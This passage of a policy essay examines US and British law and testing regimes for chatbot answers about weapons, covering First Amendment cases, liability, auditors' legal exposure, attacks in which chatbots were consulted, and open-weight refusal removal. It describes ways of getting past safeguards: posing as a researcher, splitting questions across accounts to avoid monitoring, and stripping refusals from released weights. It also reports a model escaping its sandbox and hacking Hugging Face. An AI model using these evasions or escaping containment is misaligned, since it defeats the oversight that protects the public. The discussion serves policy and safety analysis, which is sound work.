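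An older Senate bill might do more for nuclear testing. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 proposal to make the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply. The department already holds the nuclear secrets, so it could itself test a model's knowledge of weapons design. Senator Maria Cantwell argues for something similar in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, where she wants the national laboratories and experts in biodefence and nuclear security to take the lead.

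Independent auditors could probably do much of the chemical and biological testing if developers gave them enough access. For nuclear weapons, an audit requirement would achieve little unless the auditors had security clearances or the government did the nuclear testing itself. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a federal law, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

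## Can a government forbid the words or punish the company?

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes a particular chatbot answer illegal. A law that did would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects much speech that criminals find useful. Most of the exceptions American courts have allowed depend on what the speaker knew or intended. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its makers usually never see the answer.

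### The hydrogen-bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who writes it. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry from a Tennessee university, describes this as one of the few times an American court has stopped a publication in this way. Warren accepted that ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but MTSU quotes him as saying that a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

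Lawyers call an order of this kind a prior restraint. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To get one, according to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren thought that publishing information about the hydrogen bomb met that test.

The government didn't have to prove that the editors wished the country harm, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States. The Act also lets the government seek an injunction before the disclosure. This fairly low standard is easier to apply to an AI company than most of the rules courts have developed since. But Warren had an article in front of him, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. A court could order a company not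 to release a model at all, but that would also block millions of lawful answers.

The injunction restricted more than the article. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained in an interview with MPR (1979), a public radio network, that he couldn't confirm or deny what others had already published, which made it hard to explain the case in public. An auditor who thought a chatbot had revealed a nuclear secret might have the same problem.

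The case ended without a ruling from a higher court. While it was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. Mark and Scher call it the only case to have directly addressed information that is "born secret", but the decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also shows that an injunction is useful only while few people have the information, so it would achieve little against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

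### Laws that depend on intent

The government can try to punish people after they speak. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that the government can punish people for advocating crime only if their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to succeed. The phrase "directed to" requires intent. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib thinks intent would be very hard to show for a chatbot. An answer about chemistry doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and an attacker might need months to use it, so the crime is hardly imminent.

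Instructions fit better under another exception, for speech that is integral to a crime. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers. The agreement the union wanted would have been illegal, so the picketing lost its protection. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that the speech must help cause or threaten some other unlawful act, so a legislature can't avoid the First Amendment just by labelling the speech a crime. The underlying offence determines the required state of mind, which is knowledge or purpose in every example they discuss.

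The closest case to a chatbot's weapons instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a murderer used it to kill three people. When the victims' families sued, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect a publisher whose specific purpose was to help murderers, and that the instructions were far too detailed to count as abstract advocacy. Paladin later settled. But it had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals. An AI company will have disclaimed that intent in its terms of use, and will probably have spent a good deal of money training its model to refuse.

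A company also doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing in general that some of its users are dangerous. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected claims against social media companies by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies knew the group used their services, but the relatives couldn't connect the companies' algorithms closely enough to that attack. Henderson and colleagues conclude that *Rice* and *Taamneh* together rule out liability for aiding a crime in all but the most extreme AI cases. Exceptions might include a company that told its staff to reward every helpful answer, including answers to criminals, or someone who retrained a model specifically to help attackers.

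Congress addressed weapons instructions directly in 1999, after bomb-making manuals had begun to circulate online. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, in either of two situations:

- The speaker intends that someone will use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The speaker knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it for such a crime.

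The maximum sentence is 20 years, and the statute doesn't exclude information that is already public, as SB 53 does.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to poison a crowd, and it explains how. A chemist who gave the same answer would know what the user intended. But nobody can prosecute the chatbot, and no employee has read the conversation, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows what is on its servers. The company would be in a worse position if a classifier had flagged the conversation and a reviewer had read it and let it continue. This is a guess about how a court would reason, but it suggests a company should not monitor conversations unless it is prepared to act on what it finds.

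### Is a chatbot's answer anyone's speech?

All these limits on punishment apply only if the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answer. Legal scholars disagree about whether it does, partly because it isn't clear who is speaking.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. The company may have a right to speak through its model, as a newspaper owner does through reporters, though they admit the question is hard when nobody at the company could have predicted the answer. Users have a right to speak with the model's help, much as they have a right to use a camera. The three think the strongest argument is that users also have a right to hear, whether or not the speaker has rights. The government can't ban Aristotle's books, for example, even though he has no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster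 General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive propaganda from a foreign government, whatever rights the sender had.

They fear, for example, a law that stops chatbots from criticising the government or discussing abortion. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), who works at the technology policy group TechFreedom, similarly argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give.

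Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, replies that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model answers. A corporation's rights derive from those of the people in it, and the company designs the model to be able to say almost anything, including things those people have never thought of or would reject. The user asks because they don't have the answer, and the model has no constitutional rights. Salib accepts that users have an interest in listening, but thinks the government can restrict that interest more easily than speech.

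Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. If that standard applied to chatbots, preventing chemical or biological terrorism would easily meet it. But *Kleindienst* was an immigration case, and courts give the government unusual freedom over immigration. Reading a chatbot's answer on a screen seems closer to receiving mail at home, which was the issue in *Lamont*.

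Salib's other model treats a chatbot as a tool for producing speech. Courts usually let the government regulate such tools if the law serves an important interest, is reasonably well tailored to it, and leaves people other ways to communicate. Salib recommends that a law meet that test by targeting outputs that materially help someone make especially dangerous compounds, rather than banning outputs about chemistry in general.

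Even if answers are fully protected speech, a narrow law might survive. A court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution. The comparison helps regulators but is imperfect, because the people in that case knew which groups they wanted to train, whereas a chatbot usually answers unidentified users. A ban on complete instructions for a nerve agent still has a reasonable chance under either view. The dispute matters more for broad rules, such as one against discussing uranium enrichment in any detail.

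Mark and Scher warn that a court might also treat compulsory audits as a restriction on what a model may say, because most of the safety tests evaluate text. They suggest basing the tests on the risk categories that companies already use, to help show that the rules are narrow.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies and later cases

The best-known ruling on the question came from a case unrelated to weapons. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to one of the company's chatbots, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

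The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway rejected the companies' argument that May, "at least for now", writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Futurism, the companies had not explained to her satisfaction why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did dismiss claims that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

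The ruling was narrower than a finding that chatbots have no free speech rights, which is how people sometimes describe it. Conway let most claims go ahead without deciding whether the output was speech, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls a "punt". The free speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and filed a brief arguing that the decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

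No appeal court decided the question. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) reported on 7 January that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, and the judge dismissed the case within days. Companies facing sympathetic plaintiffs have good reasons to settle, so an authoritative answer may take years.

Later decisions have mostly addressed other questions. In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, ruling that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech, according to Stanciuc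 (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. A government lawyer could try the same argument against a chatbot, but a chatbot composes new text instead of arranging other people's posts as a feed does.

xAI, the company behind Grok, brought a direct First Amendment challenge in July against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures. Techdirt, a technology law blog that dislikes such tools, nevertheless thinks the ban is far too broad. A September ruling went against the company because it had waited almost three months to sue, as Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) describes, so it is weak evidence about what the First Amendment protects.

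The case most relevant to weapons concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In a similar suit over the shooting, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A woman injured in the shooting filed her own suit in October 2026, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the state's complaint to become a model for other plaintiffs whether or not it succeeds.

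### Suing over an answer

A civil suit doesn't usually require proof that the company wanted anyone to get hurt, so civil law fits cases against AI companies better than criminal law does. The plaintiff may still have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". This protection is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post.

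Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 usually won't protect a chatbot, because the model generates new text. The answer depends on the design, though:

| How the system answers | Likely protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| Quotes other people's text word for word | Strong, as for a search engine |
| Finds sources, then paraphrases and combines them | Uncertain, and weaker the more it adds |
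| Composes a new answer from what it learned in training | Unlikely in most cases |

A company might be better protected if its chatbot copies a page from a public weapons manual than if the chatbot combines forty harmless facts into a plan. Safety training can also weaken the company's legal position. If the company pays contractors to write example answers, a court is more likely to treat it as the author of what the chatbot produces. Henderson and colleagues worry that the law could discourage the safety training methods that work best.

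To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff argues instead that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. According to a commentary by AEI, a Washington think tank, lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. The commentary adds that if the First Amendment protects the output, most of these claims would probably fail unless they met the *Brandenburg* test.

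OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It also relies on Section 230 and on its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safeguards (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). A company could make the same arguments if a terrorist used its chatbot. But the argument that the misuse was unforeseeable is weak when the company has a team testing for it.

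Causation would be a harder problem for someone suing over a weapon, because in law a criminal's own decision can break the chain between an earlier mistake and the harm. In November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed claims against social media companies over the racist murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The court split 4–3, according to Peltz (2026) in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. The majority held that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable result of how Meta, Google and Reddit designed their platforms. Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the judge who cast the deciding vote emphasised the gunman's extensive research and planning.

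A chatbot that wrote the attack plan would be more closely connected to the killings than a social media feed that radicalised the killer. But someone making a biological or nuclear weapon would also have to obtain materials, practise and persist through failures. These obstacles make such an attack unlikely, but they would also make it harder to sue the company afterwards, because it could point to each independent step to argue that the attacker was the real cause. If an attack killed thousands, the damages could exceed everything the company owned, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter the company less than the danger warrants.

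### Does a bad audit result hurt the company in court?

No court seems to have decided how the law treats a chatbot's maker that knew about a dangerous answer from its own audit. Any view is therefore an inference from general legal rules, and lawyers could reasonably disagree with the one given here.

A bad red-team result probably wouldn't matter much in a criminal case. It would show that the company knew in general that its model could help an attacker, which Henderson and colleagues think is probably not enough for aiding and abetting. They say deliberately ignoring specific instances connected to a crime might be enough. A flagged conversation with a real user could be such an instance, unlike one that a red team invented.

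In a negligence case, it could matter a great deal. A well-known way to think about reasonable care is Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947, under which somebody is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a filter would cost $2 million a year and an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If the company had good reason to put the yearly chance at one in a million, the expected loss is $10,000, and leaving out the filter seems reasonable. If an audit suggests one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 million, and leaving it out looks negligent. The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate P this precisely, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly want the audit report.

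The same report helps a company that acted on it. Amazon retrained a model after its radiological finding. If somebody misused that model, Amazon could show a jury that it had looked for the problem and tried to fix it. A company is probably in the worst position if it found a dangerous answer, recorded it and released the model unchanged.

Not testing is a poor way to avoid this. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have tested, since most of its competitors do, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments anyway. Companies may still be tempted to keep audits vague, or to run them through lawyers in the hope of keeping the results confidential. Salib mentions rules that would penalise dangerous outputs found during pre-release testing. Such rules could stop a dangerous model before anyone got hurt, but they would discourage thorough testing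 if they punished companies for finding a problem rather than for failing to fix it.

### What the auditors risk

An outside auditor has to do what the terms of service forbid, such as asking for weapons instructions and trying to get past the safeguards. The company can close the auditor's account, as happened to GAO's investigators, or sue for breach of contract. A graduate student faces these risks without the support GAO has from Congress.

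Hacking law is another worry, particularly for tests of models that act by themselves. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer, the federal hacking statute treats a person, not the agent, as the one "accessing" it. Techdirt points out that the hard part is working out which person. It could be an auditor whose test agent escapes its sandbox and enters someone else's system. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it isn't obvious that coaxing a recipe out of a chatbot counts as security research.

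American weapons statutes are less of a threat to auditors. An auditor who asks about a nerve agent doesn't intend a crime of violence, so 842(p) doesn't apply. Sharing the answer with the developer is also fairly safe, because the auditor has no reason to think the developer plans to use it. The emphasis on intent makes AI companies hard to punish, and it also protects the people who test them. Secrecy law is riskier because of its "reason to believe" standard. An auditor who published a seemingly correct detail of a nuclear weapon could be in the same position as *The Progressive*, and the company's permission would be no defence.

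In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise two protections to people who research safety in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Longpre's group suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, since attackers could pose as researchers and companies could otherwise choose their own critics.

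Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2025, OpenAI offered selected researchers a $25,000 prize for breaking ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, but required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but offers nothing similar to outside testers.

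The EU's Code of Practice offers the most substantial protection. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators do not endanger the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms cover much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only for evaluators the company has accepted.

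### A stricter rule in Britain

Britain has no First Amendment under which courts can strike down an Act of Parliament, and its terrorism law depends much less than American law on what people mean to do with information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, to collect or record information "likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to view it online. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew what kind of information it was, but not that the defendant wanted to help anyone commit an attack.

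For an auditor, this nearly reverses the American position. Someone in London who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, and saves the answer, may have committed the offence unless they have a reasonable excuse. Parliament made clear in 2019 that academic research and journalism can count as reasonable excuses, and once a defendant offers evidence of an excuse, prosecutors have to disprove it. A university researcher is therefore probably safe, but a hobbyist who tests chatbots out of curiosity is at greater legal risk.

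The law may also be harder on companies. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, on purpose or recklessly. In English law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a company "discloses" what its chatbot writes, which nobody has tested. But if auditors had warned the company that its model could piece together the guard arrangements at a power station, and the company had released the model anyway, the audit would be strong evidence of recklessness.

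## What do tests of forbidden content miss?

In nearly every known case where an attacker consulted a chatbot, the weapon was a gun or a conventional explosive, so a CBRN test would not have covered the attacker's questions.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked the chatbot about explosives and where to buy some of what he needed. The local sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer". The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). A Special Forces soldier presumably knew more about explosives than most ChatGPT users, so it's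 hard to say what the answers added.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died when he detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* describes records of Bartkus using an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions, but it doesn't name the application or describe its answers. It also alleges that another man shipped him large quantities of explosive ingredients, which probably mattered more than anything a chatbot told him.

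The chatbot's contribution seems clearest in the Florida State University shooting of April 2025. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026) reports that state authorities say ChatGPT advised the gunman on which gun and ammunition to use and on when and where he would find the most victims. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation a year after the shooting. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying that prosecutors would have charged a person with murder for giving the same answers.

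OpenAI replied that the answers were factual, that the same information was widely available online and that ChatGPT did not encourage the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It had responded similarly about Las Vegas. Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use the internet, has tested this defence. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article by Hadley in CTC Sentinel, describes how the group gave harmful prompts to 27 models and compared their answers with the results of equivalent automated web searches. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the searches found. That count includes explosives, so it doesn't show how many models did this for CBRN weapons alone.

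OpenAI now relies less on the argument about public information. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated review had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for extensive conversations about gun violence scenarios. Those conversations were a warning sign, but they don't establish that ChatGPT gave any useful help.

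A car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people. Indian investigators say a man accused over the attack used ChatGPT to research rockets carrying explosives, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). Since the attack used a car bomb rather than a rocket, it isn't clear that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths.

Only one of the known cases involved a CBRN weapon, and no attack took place. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered an alleged plot to poison crowds with ricin, a plant toxin. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites an assessment that the main suspect, a doctor, used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers. He had not managed to isolate the toxin. Prosecutors charged him and two others in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets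 doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). Alexe adds that none of the more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s caused mass casualties, mostly because the toxin was crude and impure. This plot seems to have run into the same difficulty despite the reported use of a chatbot.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which people got practical help from AI, and connects them to more than 70 deaths. Some of the victims would presumably have died even if the attackers hadn't used AI. The German broadcaster DW cites analysts who saw a notable rise in such cases in 2025. Tech Against Terrorism's record leaves out anyone who gave up after a refusal and anyone the police haven't caught, so the absence of a successful CBRN attack is only weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

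### When should a company call the police?

Far more people have asked chatbots about biological weapons than police have caught trying to make them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that, since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, says some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to.

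Some of these users may have been students, novelists or people testing the chatbot's limits, and there is no public evidence that any of them made anything. The laboratory trials also suggest that an accurate guide may be of little use to a novice. But the report does show that the safeguards failed. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in the summer of 2025, yet employees kept finding problematic answers after its release.

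Other developers have had similar cases. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company calls the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This rule suits shootings better than biological weapons. Someone who owns a gun can act the same day, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may need months, and may have finished the hardest part of the work before an attack looks imminent.

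The rule didn't work well for the Tumbler Ridge shooting either. OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about the suspect's account in June 2025 but decided the account didn't meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. It banned the account instead. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new guidelines, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026).

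OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned biological weapons.

A company that refers 200 cases a quarter could probably have referred the most serious of several hundred biological requests too. A better argument for restraint is that referrals might send counterterrorism police to a curious teenager and discourage people from asking legitimate questions. It would still make sense to give the severity of the possible harm and the user's persistence more weight than how soon an attack might come.

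The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers to tell the authorities within seven days about dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including those involving CBRN threats. It might cover near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out. The law's definition of an incident would determine whether one user's alarming conversation counted.

### Questions that look harmless one at a time

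Many content tests grade one answer to one prompt. But a person with a dangerous project can ask a long series of questions, none of which looks alarming by itself, and then combine the answers. These tests therefore tend to underestimate how much help a patient user can get.

Hadley's results suggest that safeguards depend heavily on what users say about themselves. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 graded answers, each to a single question with no follow-up. The models complied 17 per cent of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the time when the same request came from a supposed researcher. An attacker who splits a project into parts may not need to give a reason at all. Hadley also argues that small amounts of help, including encouragement, add up over a long conversation.

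A little probability theory helps explain why splitting works. Suppose that people who are making a weapon ask a certain kind of question r times as often as everyone else does. If a user asks n such questions, and each is independent evidence, then:

odds that the user is making a weapon = starting odds × rⁿ

Say the starting odds are 1 in 10 million and r is 10. One question raises the odds to 1 in a million, which is far too low to justify acting. Five questions from the same user raise them to 1 in 100, which would justify a closer look. If the user asks each question from a different account, every account stays at 1 in a million. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats the questions as independent, but a student writing an essay also asks several related questions in a row.

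The obvious remedy is to monitor a user's whole history. Anthropic's second-stage review of flagged nuclear conversations does something like this, and OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT more cautious when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Neither measure helps much if an attacker splits the questions among several companies' chatbots. Alexe wants companies to share information about patterns of misuse involving toxins. That could help, but following individuals from one chatbot to another would seriously intrude on their privacy.

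Uplift trials already deal with much of this problem, because participants can ask whatever they like in any order. If twenty innocent questions help someone produce a better plan, the improvement appears in the results. The objection therefore applies mostly to refusal rates, and only slightly to tests that measure what people can do.

### What a refusal leaves in place

A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation. While the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, it has no such control over the copies people have downloaded.

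People have found cheap ways to remove a model's tendency to refuse. Two models altered this way in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests. Hadley points out that the alteration can damage a model's performance and is less certain to work on the largest models. Large models are also harder to run. Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, far too many for a home computer. But somebody with the right equipment could remove such a model's safeguards and offer it to the public as a service.

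Testing whether the official version of an open-weight model refuses requests reveals little about what an attacker will get from it. A developer would do better to test a version with the refusals removed, before it commits to publishing the model. Hadley recommends testing how well open-weight models resist having their refusals removed, and says no major laboratory has publicly reported this for its newest models.

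Another response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had only learned to refuse. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

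The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could recover some of what its developer had removed. The models in the experiment were also small by today's standards, and a more capable one might work out part of the missing material from ordinary chemistry and biology.

How much users lose depends on how much the developer removes. A narrow filter might take out little more than a few laboratory methods, but a broad one would make the model worse at vaccine research. The developer of a closed model can give a vetted virologist access to knowledge withheld from everyone else, while a filtered open-weight model has the same gaps for a virologist as for a terrorist. This may be acceptable, since the virologist can use a different model and the developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

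### Harm without instructions

The Decoder reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A test that checks a model's answers for forbidden content couldn't have caught this danger, because the model did the hacking itself, without anyone having to act on an answer.

Tests of hacking ability are quite different. The British and American government institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to Hadley, the model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

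A hacking agent also avoids the obstacles that have protected people from weapons of mass destruction, since it needs no fissile material or skilled manual work and is easy to copy. But most hacking causes financial losses rather than deaths, and an attack that killed thousands of people would probably have to disable something like a hospital network or a power grid for a long time.

Developers and governments have acted on much of this objection. The large companies test separately for hacking and autonomous action, and the process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures only cyber capabilities. Few people now treat a weapons refusal rate as a measure of a model's overall safety, and the reason for asking models about weapons remains. If anything, agents make weapons testing harder, because a model that can place orders and manage a project could help an attacker in ways that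 a written answer can't. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in a category that included planning by AI agents.

### Do rare catastrophes crowd out common harms?

Some critics accept that weapons tests measure something real but think the tests get too much attention. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons had obscured the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and target selection. In their view, a company whose models pass every bioweapons test could still sell a system that leads to the wrong people being killed.

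Hadley makes a similar argument about crime. He thinks people should worry less about whether a chatbot can explain a nuclear bomb and more about how criminals already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. He argues that guarding against a hypothetical threat takes time away from addressing harms that are already killing people. He also believes developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected, which would explain why the models in his pilot did better on explosives than on the everyday work of a terrorist group.

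These arguments would be stronger with evidence that the effort could go to other problems instead. A virologist who writes test questions for a chatbot would not otherwise be investigating fraud, and a company can fund both. Some of the work also has several uses. For example, a system that detects worrying patterns in a user's biology questions could be adapted to detect plans for a shooting.

The critics have a better case about lawmakers' attention, which is harder to expand. SB 53's weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons, so it would not apply to any of the shootings or car bombings described here, however much a chatbot had helped. OpenAI tightened its rules on violence in 2026, but only after people had died.

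### One expected death a year

Defenders of the focus on catastrophe can reply that rarity is only half of the calculation. The expected harm from an event is its probability multiplied by its size. If chatbots add a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, then:

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

In almost every year nobody would die, but over a very long period the average would be one death a year. On this view, it would be a mistake to ignore the danger just because such an attack has never happened. An attack on that scale would also be irreversible. Companies can improve their defences against fraud by learning from a thousand cases, but they need to prevent even the first engineered pandemic.

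The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the probability:

| Yearly chance that chatbots add | Expected deaths a year, if an attack kills a million |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

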